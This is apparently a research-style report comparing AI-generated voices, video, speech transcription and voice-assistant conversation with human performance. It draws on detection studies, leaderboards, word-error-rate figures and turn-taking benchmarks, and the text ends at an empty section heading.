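To impersonate someone convincingly, a generated voice has to sound both human and like that person. It can do one without the other, for example by being recognizable but having an unnatural rhythm. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a robocall that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

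Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested realism and identity separately at the University of California, Berkeley. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. The clips averaged about five seconds.

In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. They weren't told about AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs of different but similar-sounding people, so listeners weren't simply giving it for every pair.

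In the realism test, another 300 listeners judged single clips, half of them clones. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.73. Clones therefore passed for human 39% of the time. The 80% figure is about twice as high because it measures how often clones passed for the same person, not how often they sounded human.

Listeners did much worse in a British experiment, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people heard 40 real speakers and 40 clones read one sentence each. They called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero.

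Both teams used ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool, but they prepared the clips differently. Lavan and colleagues gave it about four minutes of speech from each person, while Barrington and colleagues gave it only two recorded responses. Lavan's team also regenerated clones with obvious faults and removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned voices. These differences probably explain part of the gap.

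Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) retested the same voices in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* and found slightly more sensitivity. They played each voice once to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who were right 54% of the time. The listeners' average d′ was 0.20, which is small but significantly above zero. The two results are compatible because the margin of error in the earlier experiment reaches about 0.22.

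Lavan and colleagues found that listeners were better at detecting generic ElevenLabs voices, which don't copy a particular speaker, than clones. Listeners called only 41% of the generic voices human, and d′ rose to 1.30. They also called 81% of the real voices human, compared with 62% when the same recordings were played alongside clones, so convincing fakes seem to have made listeners doubt real voices.

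### Five tests of recent video models

The lowest accuracy in recent video tests comes from Runway's test of its own model, Gen-4.5, on 1,043 people, described in *The Turing Reel* (January 2026). Runway had the model generate five seconds of video from the first frame of each stock video in a set, and used the first result each time, unedited. Each participant judged ten real and ten generated clips, and 57.1% of the answers were right. Drew reports in *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds* that the company devised the test when its own employees began to struggle to tell generated clips from real ones.

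In December 2025, Runway had advertised Gen-4.5's photorealistic visuals as "indistinguishable from real-world footage". The test contradicts this, though not by much. Participants scored seven percentage points above chance (a d′ of about 0.36), and they gave almost 21,000 answers, far too many for luck to explain the difference.

Runway's headline result, that over 90% of people could not reliably tell generated video from real, is weak evidence about how many people are good at this. The company counted participants as successful detectors only if they got at least 15 of 20 clips right, and 99 did. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run would fall short in 58% of such tests. If all the participants had been equally skilled, each with a 57.1% chance of being right on any clip, about 83 of them would still have reached 15 by luck.

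University researchers have reported higher accuracy. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), from universities in South Korea and Pakistan, tested three video models on people recruited through university mailing lists and online forums. None of them had professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video production. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults in November 2025. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a laboratory experiment with Veo 3.1. VideoASMR-Bench, originally called the Video Reality Test, also included a small test with human judges.

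| Test | Video models | People | Clips | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Gen-4.5 | 1,043 | 5 seconds, first result used | 57.1% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 87 | 8–12 seconds, silent, best of several | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 973 | Silent, on a loop, screened for realism | 62.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 40 | 5 seconds, shown twice | 78.4% |
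| Wang and colleagues | Veo 3.1 Fast and three open models | 10 | Close-up clips, with sound where available | 87.5% |

The content of the clips probably explains much of the spread. Shi and colleagues used scenes from Physics-IQ, the benchmark of filmed experiments, which give a model many chances to make a visible mistake. In one clip, juice poured from a dispenser but the level inside never fell. Eye tracking showed that viewers mostly followed the stream on the first viewing and looked more at the level on the second. Runway's participants also had time to watch each clip twice, so the second viewing alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. They were right 58–65% of the time on videos of people and 45–47% of the time on videos of animals and architecture.

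Wang and colleagues tested people on ASMR videos, in which close-up cutting, tapping or brushing makes soft, detailed sounds. The ten judges, some of whom were video generation researchers, were right 81% of the time even when the generated videos came from Veo 3.1 Fast, the hardest model to detect. With so few judges, the test can't show how the public would do.

Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' study had a slight ability to tell Veo 3 clips from real ones, with a d′ of about 0.18. They called 43% of the Veo 3 clips generated, but only 36% of the real ones. Judged by the 43% alone, they would seem to have done worse than guessing, which again shows why accuracy needs a second measure. Xue and colleagues' participants did not favour either answer, and their d′ was 0.66.

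### What moves the result

Choosing the best of several outputs makes detection harder and changes what a test measures. Runway's method measures how convincing a typical output is. Sarfraz and colleagues' method is closer to what happens when someone posts a fake online, because that person can also discard the failures.

Compression could hide faults by removing fine detail from real and generated clips alike. Barrington and colleagues saved all their audio in one format, and Runway matched the resolution of its clips. These steps keep people from using file quality to tell the clips apart, but they don't show how much harder the task would be on a poor phone line or in a video forwarded many times.

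In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), people who had received a warning rated a fake video of a witness as much more likely to be a deepfake than people who hadn't. We can't tell from ratings of a fake alone whether the warning improved their judgement or would have made them doubt a real video too. Asking people in a test whether a clip is real or generated also warns them that it may be fake, so Ivory and colleagues suspect that detection rates are substantially lower in everyday life.

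Training has had mixed results. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% when people had help such as feedback, support from AI or exaggerated versions of the fakes. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found an average of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve the detection of deepfake faces. But in a voice experiment that Nautilus described, hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved detection by less than 4%, and replaying the clips didn't help.

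Knowing the speaker may help more. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, lists familiarity with the subject among the influences on performance. Barrington and colleagues' listeners had heard only a few seconds of each speaker, whereas a parent has heard their child's voice for years. Their identity result is therefore weak evidence about whether a clone would fool someone's family.

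### From short clips to long scenes and live calls

A near-chance score shows that ordinary people can't reliably tell whether a single short clip of the kind tested is real by watching or listening to it, without information about its source. People's confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of participants got 45% of the clips right, but on average they had placed themselves at the 59th percentile of American adults.

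Longer clips give viewers more evidence. If each additional five seconds were as informative as the first five, and independent of them, sensitivity (d′) would grow with the square root of the clip's length. Runway's d′ would rise from 0.36 at five seconds to 0.36 × √6 ≈ 0.88 at 30 seconds (about 67% accuracy) and 1.76 at two minutes (about 81%). Actual clips won't fit these assumptions exactly, since the same fault may repeat, but long scenes also give new faults time to appear.

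These tests can't confirm or refute a forecast that most viewers will mistake a 30-second clip with speech for a recording. Viewers mistook 57% of Sarfraz and colleagues' Veo 3 clips for real ones, but those clips were silent and at most 12 seconds long. The figure for Runway's five-second clips was 44%.

A fake voice could be easier to detect in a live call than in a recording, because the listener can ask questions and the impersonator can't discard a bad answer. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a preprint of the same study, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) suggested keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted speech and 57% for scripted speech, though the difference was not statistically significant. However, people who answer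 the phone are not usually listening for a fake, which could help the impersonator. A fair test of live calls would need real conversations and listeners who don't know in advance that the caller might be a machine.

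## How good are machines at reading aloud and transcribing speech?

A synthetic voice that passes for human in a five-second clip may still misread a date or stress the wrong word. Developers therefore score naturalness, resemblance to the copied voice and correct wording separately. Transcription scores depend heavily on the recordings and on the rules for counting errors, even though there is usually one correct answer.

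### Rating a synthetic voice

The standard measure of naturalness is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) tests generated speech in Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan. It tells listeners to ignore wrong words and mispronunciations and judge only whether the speech sounds like a native speaker's, so a fluent reading of the wrong sentence can score 5.

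*TTSDS2* (2025) describes a comparative test, in which listeners hear two clips and rate one against the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). This can reveal differences between clips that would each get a 5 if rated separately. It also describes a speaker-similarity test, in which listeners rate from 1 to 5 how alike the voices in two clips are. Software can also estimate similarity by converting each voice into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

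Developers usually measure the intelligibility of synthetic speech by having a model transcribe it and counting the differences from the original text. Gradium, a company that sells speech models, inspected the remaining errors on one such benchmark and found that very few were misreadings. In most cases, the transcription model had wrongly transcribed correct speech, the original text contained a typo, or the software had treated two ways of writing the same thing as different. A further fall in the error rate would therefore be weak evidence that the voice had improved.

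### Why one 4.5 is not another

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the clips are. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) studied this through a series of listening tests, each limited to a smaller group of the better systems. In a hypothetical example, the same listeners might give a voice 4.5 among mostly robotic-sounding clips but 3.5 among recordings of actors.

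Playback equipment and listeners' moods also affect the ratings. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) therefore advises researchers to compare their system with a rival in the same listening test, rather than copy the rival's score from another paper. Even within one test, MOS saturates as systems improve, according to *Position* (2025).

### Two claims of human parity

In *NaturalSpeech*, Microsoft researchers Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) claimed human-level quality for a model of the same name. They used LJSpeech, about 24 hours of one woman reading from non-fiction books. Listeners rated the model's sentences almost exactly equal to her recordings of the same text, with an average comparative score of −0.01. The paper defined human-level quality as no statistically significant difference from the recordings. That standard is easier to meet with fewer listeners,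 because a small test can miss a real difference. The test also covered only single sentences, in a voice the model had trained on.

VALL-E 2, another Microsoft model, had the harder task of copying unfamiliar voices from a few seconds of speech. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the model on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and VCTK, in which many speakers read short sentences. They claimed parity with human speech because the model did better than the real recordings on transcription errors, comparative naturalness and speaker similarity. Fewer transcription errors are odd evidence of human likeness, since a model can achieve them by speaking more clearly than people do. Microsoft did not release VALL-E 2, so outsiders couldn't test it on other material.

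### Speech arenas in 2026

Public rankings now compare far more systems than those papers did. In Artificial Analysis' speech arenas, listeners hear two models read the same text and must choose one. Its *Speech Arena Leaderboard* listed 92 models in early August 2026, some released as far back as 2016. All were rated on one scale, so the ratings give a rough history. The last column shows the result of applying the Elo formula to each model's rating gap from the August leader.

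| Period | Best-rated model released in that period | Rating, August 2026 | Listeners preferring the August leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | WaveNet | 902 | 87% |
| 2023 | TTS-1 HD | 1,102 | 68% |
| 2024 | Turbo v2.5 | 1,098 | 68% |
| 2025 | Speech 2.6 HD | 1,132 | 64% |
| January–July 2026 | Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | – |

Between late 2023 and late 2025, the best rating rose by only 30 points, which means listeners would prefer the newer model 54% of the time. As with video, someone who checked the ranking at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled. The best rating then rose by 97 points in nine months, and the 17 highest-rated models in August had all come out in 2026. The top-rated model cost $10 per million characters, or about $5 for a 500,000-character novel. Eleven v3, in tenth place, cost ten times as much.

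This arena uses each company's own voices, so a model can win votes because its voice is pleasant. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a second arena where every model clones the same professionally recorded voices, eight of them for English. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS led that second arena with 1,177 points in September, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* ranked the Plus version first in the arena for companies' own voices, with 1,349 points. As with the video rankings, these ratings can't be compared across arenas, and they can be compared with August's only if the anchor model stayed the same.

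The August ranking compares machines only with one another. In Deccan AI's blind test, listeners also compare synthetic clips with recordings of native speakers, and they can answer that both sound natural or that neither does.

### Difficult text, long books and smaller languages

Ordinary sentences no longer challenge the best models much, so researchers write harder ones. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on emotions, non-word sounds such as laughter, foreign words, complicated syntax, questions, and awkward strings such as web addresses and formulas. It has 1,645 items, and a model that can interpret audio judges the results, including whether the intonation suits the sentence. Stressing the wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence such as "I didn't say *she* took it", and a transcript would not show the mistake.

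Artificial Analysis has people check pronunciation. Each model reads the same sentences, and at least three reviewers judge nearly every clip. They check whether "wound" rhymes with "sound" or "spooned" as the context requires, whether "Chapter XVII" is read as "chapter seventeen", and whether an email address is read exactly right. The score is the share of "yes" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers.

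Tests of separate sentences easily miss problems that arise in long readings. If a model misreads one sentence in 500, a 50-sentence test has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes, but a reading of a 5,000-sentence novel would contain about ten. A narrator also has to pronounce a character's name the same way in every chapter. Microsoft designed VibeVoice 1.5B, released in August 2025, to generate up to 90 minutes of speech with several speakers. It was only 75th in the August ranking, but that ranking is based on votes on separate readings, which don't measure whether a model can keep its voices steady for an hour.

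Tests in smaller languages lack both listeners and suitable scoring software. *PashtoTTS-Bench* aims for 16 native listeners and treats results from fewer as preliminary. It does not use a program that predicts MOS, because the program was trained mainly on English and Japanese listening tests. *TTSDS2* offers an automatic score meant to work across languages and kinds of recording. It was the only one of 16 metrics whose correlation with listeners' scores stayed above 0.50 in every case, though that is still modest agreement.

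Rankings of text-to-speech models are covering more languages. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* ranks models in Indian languages by listeners' choices between pairs of clips. The listeners also rate six qualities, including whether the voice says words that aren't in the text. In September 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face launched a leaderboard for open and multilingual models (*Open TTS Leaderboard*, 2026).

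### Counting errors in a transcript

Researchers score transcription by word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I)/N

*S* is the number of words the system replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says "please send the signed form to Anna before noon today", which is ten words, and the transcript reads "please send the signed farm to Anna before today". The transcript has one substitution ("farm" for "form") and one deletion ("noon"), so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0)/10 = 20%. Because added words count as errors but not towards *N*, the rate can exceed 100%.

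Before counting errors, software removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters or "25" for "twenty-five". Mistakes in the reference transcript matter more as systems improve. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives an example from the European Parliament in which the original reference omitted a speaker's opening "Thank you". Compared with that 16-word reference, a perfect transcript would have had two "added" words and a WER of 12.5%. Artificial Analysis corrected its references in February 2026.

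### Microsoft's telephone results

Microsoft announced in October 2016 that it had reached human parity in transcription. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of a system on two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, people talk to friends and relatives. Professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and the system had 5.8% and 11.0%.

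Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM soon revised the human figures. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had professionals transcribe the same calls with more careful checking. The best transcriber's error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on Switchboard that August, but machines were still far behind on CallHome, where IBM's own system had an error rate of 10.3%.

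Switchboard also favored the machines, because its training recordings included calls of the same kind by 36 of the 40 speakers in the test.

### Error rates in 2026

The main public comparisons no longer include those telephone calls. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking that covered 86 systems by March 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* tests commercial services. The clean and noisy audiobook figures in the table come from Inscribe's *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026), which tests five systems that the company uses in its app.

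| Material | Lowest WER | System | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobook readings | 2.12% | Apple SpeechAnalyzer | July 2026 |
| Harder, noisier audiobook readings | 4.56% | Apple SpeechAnalyzer | July 2026 |
| Short English clips from eight test sets | 5.42% | Cohere Labs Transcribe | March 2026 |
| Long English talks, interviews and earnings calls | 7.32% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | March 2026 |
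| Readings in five other European languages | 2.67% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | March 2026 |
| Voice-assistant speech, parliament and earnings calls | 1.7% | Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | November 2026 |

OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, a widely used open model, had an error rate of 4.81% on languages other than English, such as German and Portuguese, compared with 7.44% on short English clips and 11.2% on long recordings. This doesn't mean the other languages are easier to transcribe, because their test sets consist of people reading aloud, whereas the English ones include meetings and interviews. In Artificial Analysis' list, the model's error rate ranged from 4.1% to 10.1% depending on which company was running it, so the score depends on the service as well as the model.

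Error rates fell during 2026. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current set of recordings in February, Scribe v2 had the lowest rate, 2.3%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. By November the lowest rate was 1.7%. The counting rules had changed slightly, but Scribe v2's rate had fallen only to 2.2%, so nearly all of the fall came from better systems.

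Transcription is still much less accurate for some speakers. DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, developed an open model for children's speech that made roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. Even so, DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports a WER of 31% for children aged three and four, compared with 5% for those aged 12 and over.

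Accents can also make a large difference to accuracy. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found that five companies' systems had an average WER of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. An average over many speakers doesn't show such gaps. The Open ASR Leaderboard has since added recordings in five accents, and *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more in November.

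*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) extended transcription to more than 1,600 languages, compared with Whisper's 99. The wider coverage comes with lower accuracy in English, where the best Omnilingual ASR model had a word error rate of 8.14% and ranked 53rd in March.

A transcript of a conversation can have every word right but attribute some of them to the wrong speaker. Artificial Analysis measures speaker attribution separately, using conversations between two to eight people. If a system assigns 12 of 200 words to the wrong speaker and detects no speaker for another 4, its error rate is (12 + 4)/200 = 8%.

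### Familiar recordings and invented sentences

A low error rate can mean that the test resembles the training data. LibriSpeech, for instance, includes about 960 hours of training recordings from the same audiobook project as its test clips, so a model can be trained on the same kind of reading without being trained on the test itself. Srivastav and colleagues also say they can't rule out that some models were trained on the test recordings. They use several test sets so that a suspiciously good result on one stands out. Artificial Analysis protects against this better by basing half of its score on recordings it keeps private.

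Transcripts can also contain text that nobody spoke. Whisper writes one word at a time, using both the audio and the words it has already written. During a pause or an unclear passage, it may continue with a likely sentence. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found entirely invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts checked. Those transcripts date from 2023, so the figure may not apply to newer systems.

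Word error rate (WER) gives invented words the same weight as other errors. A made-up ten-word sentence in a 1,000-word interview adds one percentage point, the same as ten misspelled names. A reader may notice a misspelled name, but a fluent sentence about a medicine the patient never mentioned looks like the rest of the transcript.

Even ordinary errors vary in importance. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test with 1,482 details that must be transcribed exactly, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a word error rate (WER) near 10%, but Whisper got 87.31% of the details right and Parakeet 78.81%, a difference of about 126 details.

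### Where machines match people

Machines transcribe clear English audiobooks more accurately than the paid online workers tested in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015). The workers' error rates were 5.8% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings and 12.7% on its harder ones, more than twice those of Apple's system in 2026. Careful professionals might do better than these workers, as IBM's did on telephone calls. The leaderboards give no human error rate for meetings, interviews or small children's speech, so readers can't tell from a score of 7.32% or 31% how far machines are from people on that material.

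The evidence that machines read aloud as well as people is strongest for single sentences in English. NaturalSpeech matched one human reader in side-by-side ratings, and listeners in a study by Lavan and colleagues could not reliably tell commercial voice clones from human recordings. Neither result covers a whole audiobook. To test that, listeners would need to hear entire chapters read by a model and by a professional narrator, without knowing which is which, and judge the characters' voices and the pacing as well as the sound of each sentence.

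## How close is a spoken exchange with AI to human conversation?

Conversation takes more than transcribing speech and reading text aloud. A speaker also has to notice when the other person has finished, reply promptly, stop when interrupted and say something useful. Voice assistants follow two main designs, which differ in where delays arise and in how much of the user's tone reaches the model that writes the reply.

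### One sentence through two designs

Suppose a traveller sighs and tells an airline's assistant, "Oh, great. Can you move me to … Thursday?" In a cascaded system, a detector treats the turn as finished after a set length of silence. A transcription model then writes out the words, a language model composes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. If the detector waits 0.6 seconds, transcription takes 0.3, the language model takes 0.7 to start its reply and the text-to-speech model takes 0.3 to start speaking (invented figures), the traveller waits 1.9 seconds to hear anything.

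Transcription removes the tone. The language model receives "Oh, great" without the sigh, and may answer as if the traveller were pleased. ChatGPT's first Voice Mode worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), Voice Mode's average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and GPT-4 could not directly detect tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers.

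A single speech-to-speech model takes in the sound itself, so cues such as a sigh reach the network that produces the reply, though the model may not respond to them sensibly. The same network generates the voice and can make it sound apologetic. OpenAI trained GPT-4o this way and reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds.

A single model can still speak at the wrong time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was a single model but relied on silence to detect the end of a turn. The traveller's pause before "Thursday" could therefore trigger a reply too early.

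Full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, do not need such a rule. Moshi, an early example from 2024, works in steps of 80 milliseconds. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes the model as processing the user's audio, its own text and its own audio together. At each step it predicts the next piece of its text, then eight audio tokens for its voice. It can generate silence while the user talks, or start speaking before the user stops. *WavChat* (2024) puts Moshi's delay at 160 milliseconds in theory, or two steps, and 200 in practice.

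The two designs have since become harder to tell apart. OpenAI's GPT-Live, launched in July 2026, is a full-duplex model that passes difficult questions to a separate text model and keeps talking while it waits. ElevenLabs sells Eleven Realtime as a speech-to-speech model, but *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) says the company built it on a cascaded architecture. Its larger version starts speaking after an average of 0.57 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, so cascades don't have to be as slow as ChatGPT's was. A cascade can save time by reading the first sentence aloud while the language model is still writing the second.

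### How fast people answer, and how fast machines do

People usually leave very short gaps between turns. Stivers and colleagues (2009) studied ten languages in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* and found that each language's average gap was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives that mean as 208 milliseconds, with language averages ranging from 7 for Japanese to 469 for Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds.

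The 208-millisecond figure is a demanding standard for a voice assistant because it comes from answers to yes-or-no questions, and the researchers counted nods and audible intakes of breath as the start of a response. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) also cites a study of American telephone calls between friends, in which the average gap was 345 to 456 milliseconds, depending on how the software detected speech. So about 0.4 seconds is a fairer target for a machine on the phone.

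People can answer this quickly only because they predict when a turn will end. Levinson and Torreira report that preparing to say even one word takes about 600 milliseconds, so speakers must begin preparing while the other person is still talking. Even with two replies prepared, waiting for silence and then choosing between them would take about 550 milliseconds. A machine that waits for silence has a similar problem, because shortening the wait speeds up its replies but also makes it interrupt the speaker during more pauses.

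The table compares reported delays for several systems.

| System | Date | Delay | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice Mode with GPT-4 | Before May 2024 | 5.4 s | Developer's average |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.32 s | Developer's average |
| Moshi | 2024 | 0.2 s | Reported delay in practice |
| Advanced Voice Mode | July 2026 | About 1.3 s | Median on a phone |
| GPT-Live-1 | July 2026 | About 1.1 s | Median on a phone |
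| Phonic 1.1 | December 2026 | 0.80 s | Average through the developer interface |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | December 2026 | 0.81 s | Average through the developer interface |
| Gemini 4 Live | December 2026 | 0.39 s | Average through the developer interface |

The phone figures are from Agora's *OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It* (2026). Agora sells network services for voice agents, so it has an interest in showing that delays matter. It played recorded speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth, 30 times per condition, and timed the replies from audio recordings. These delays include the network and the app, which may be why they are so much longer than the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's figure described the model rather than the product people used, so it was not good evidence for forecasters that people could already talk to a machine at human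 speed.

GPT-Live's timing was better than Advanced Voice Mode's mainly because it was more consistent. Nine in ten of GPT-Live's replies began within about 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for Advanced Voice Mode. When a tenth of the data packets sent from the phone were lost, GPT-Live's median delay rose by 0.3 seconds and Advanced Voice Mode's by 2.4 seconds.

Even a steady delay of 1.1 seconds could lead a listener to wrongly expect a refusal or other unwelcome answer. In human conversation, gaps of 0.7 seconds or more are associated with such answers, and people start to suspect one after about 0.6 seconds. They may make more allowance for a machine.

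Tests of response time also count phrases spoken before the answer starts, such as the "let me check that" GPT-Live may say while the other model works. Agora suggests timing the acknowledgement, the start of the answer and its completion separately. So the fastest current models start speaking within the human range for phone calls, but the published figures don't show whether their answers arrive as quickly.

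### How tests measure interruptions and pauses

Human speakers overlap often but briefly. In Levinson and Torreira's analysis of 348 American phone calls, 30% of changes of speaker involved overlap, but both people were talking at once only 3.8% of the time. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a backchannel or other brief agreement, such as "mm-hm" or "yeah". A backchannel shows that somebody is listening and does not claim the turn. An AI system must therefore stop when a user says "wait, not that one" but keep talking when the user says "mm-hm".

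Full-Duplex-Bench, introduced in 2025, plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and checks whether the model starts speaking. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), the model should stay silent in 353 clips where the user pauses and speak in 119 where the user has finished. If it starts talking in 20 of the 353 pauses, its false-start rate is 5.7%. A model that never spoke would get a perfect score on pauses, so the two results are informative only together. The first version also has 200 interruptions and 55 clips that call for at most a backchannel, a brief acknowledgment such as "mm-hm".

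Version 1.5 tests what a model does when it hears another voice while speaking. According to *DiffuPlex* (2026), the test's 498 examples consist of 200 interruptions by the user, 98 backchannels, 100 remarks by the user to somebody else and 100 cases of background speech.

Artificial Analysis runs only the part of this benchmark that covers pauses, the ends of turns, interruptions and backchannels. Google's models improved from 44.0% for a preview version from December 2025 to 94.5% for Gemini 4 Live. In early December 2026, StepAudio 3 Realtime led with 98.9%, and several others were close behind. OpenAI's model from December 2024 scores 89.8%, so its successors had little room to improve.

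The choice of test situations can hide a large improvement. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. On Artificial Analysis' subset of the benchmark, the two models score about the same, with 95.7% for the best version of the older model and 94.9% or 97.3% for GPT-Live-1, depending on the text model behind it. OpenAI also tested background speech and remarks to other people, which Artificial Analysis leaves out, and these probably account for much of the difference between the two sets of results.

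Agora's test supports that explanation. When it played background speech while the assistant was talking, Advanced Voice Mode wrongly stopped in 20 of 30 trials and GPT-Live in none. But GPT-Live took about 1.4 seconds to stop for real interruptions, half a second longer than its predecessor. By comparison, three-quarters of the overlaps in the American phone calls lasted no more than about half a second. GPT-Live also made a new kind of mistake, answering background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second periods in a noisy room where nobody was addressing it.

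Scores from short clips may not carry over to whole conversations. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scores 95.7% on Artificial Analysis' subset, so if the four parts count equally, it handles at least 83% of backchannels correctly. But *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in simulated phone calls with noise and varied accents. It correctly ignored only 6% of backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people, averaged across the three categories, so its backchannel score was at most 18%. Noise, different software settings and different definitions could all contribute to the gap. *TurnBench* (2026) criticizes full-duplex benchmarks for defining backchannels and interruptions differently from one another.

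*TurnBench* tested 14 systems using the same definitions. The best one detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 milliseconds. That system only detects these events, so an assistant built on it would need more time to act.

### Reasoning from spoken questions

Big Bench Audio tests whether a model can reason about a question it hears. It has 1,000 questions adapted from a text benchmark and read by synthetic voices. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, a quarter ask whether an argument is valid, a quarter whether a series of steps returns to its starting point, and a quarter whether somebody in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. The rest ask the model to count objects. In the original version, described in Hugging Face's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning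 with Big Bench Audio*, software transcribed each spoken answer and a language model compared it with the official answer.

The best models now get almost every question right. GPT-4o mini Realtime, from December 2024, scores 68.9%, and OpenAI's model from August 2025 scores 83.3%. Ming-3.0-audio-flash leads with 99.8%. Even a perfect text model could beat that by only 0.2 points, so the loss from text to speech has practically disappeared on this kind of question. Moshi scores 4.4%, while random guessing would get at least 37.5% because three of the four categories have only two possible answers. Moshi must therefore often have failed to give a usable answer.

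Reasoning often delays the reply. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scores 71.3% at its minimal reasoning setting and starts speaking after 0.96 seconds. At the high setting it scores 96.6% but takes 2.99 seconds. Gemini 4 Live scores 98.3% with a delay of 0.39 seconds, so newer models can largely avoid this trade-off on questions of this length. A model can score well on turn-taking and still answer too slowly for conversation. StepAudio 3 Realtime leads on turn-taking but takes 8.83 seconds to start answering these questions.

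The questions in Big Bench Audio are complete and cleanly worded, whereas people correct themselves as they speak. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) uses 452 recorded conversations of three to eight turns, with unscripted speech that includes hesitations and other people talking. It tests whether a model can use earlier information, keep following an instruction, stay consistent, and handle "voice editing". In an invented example of voice editing, a user who says "book a table for four, no, sorry, five" wants a table for five. Ray and colleagues point out that the benchmark scores only one response per conversation, so it doesn't measure whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

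### Completing a task by voice

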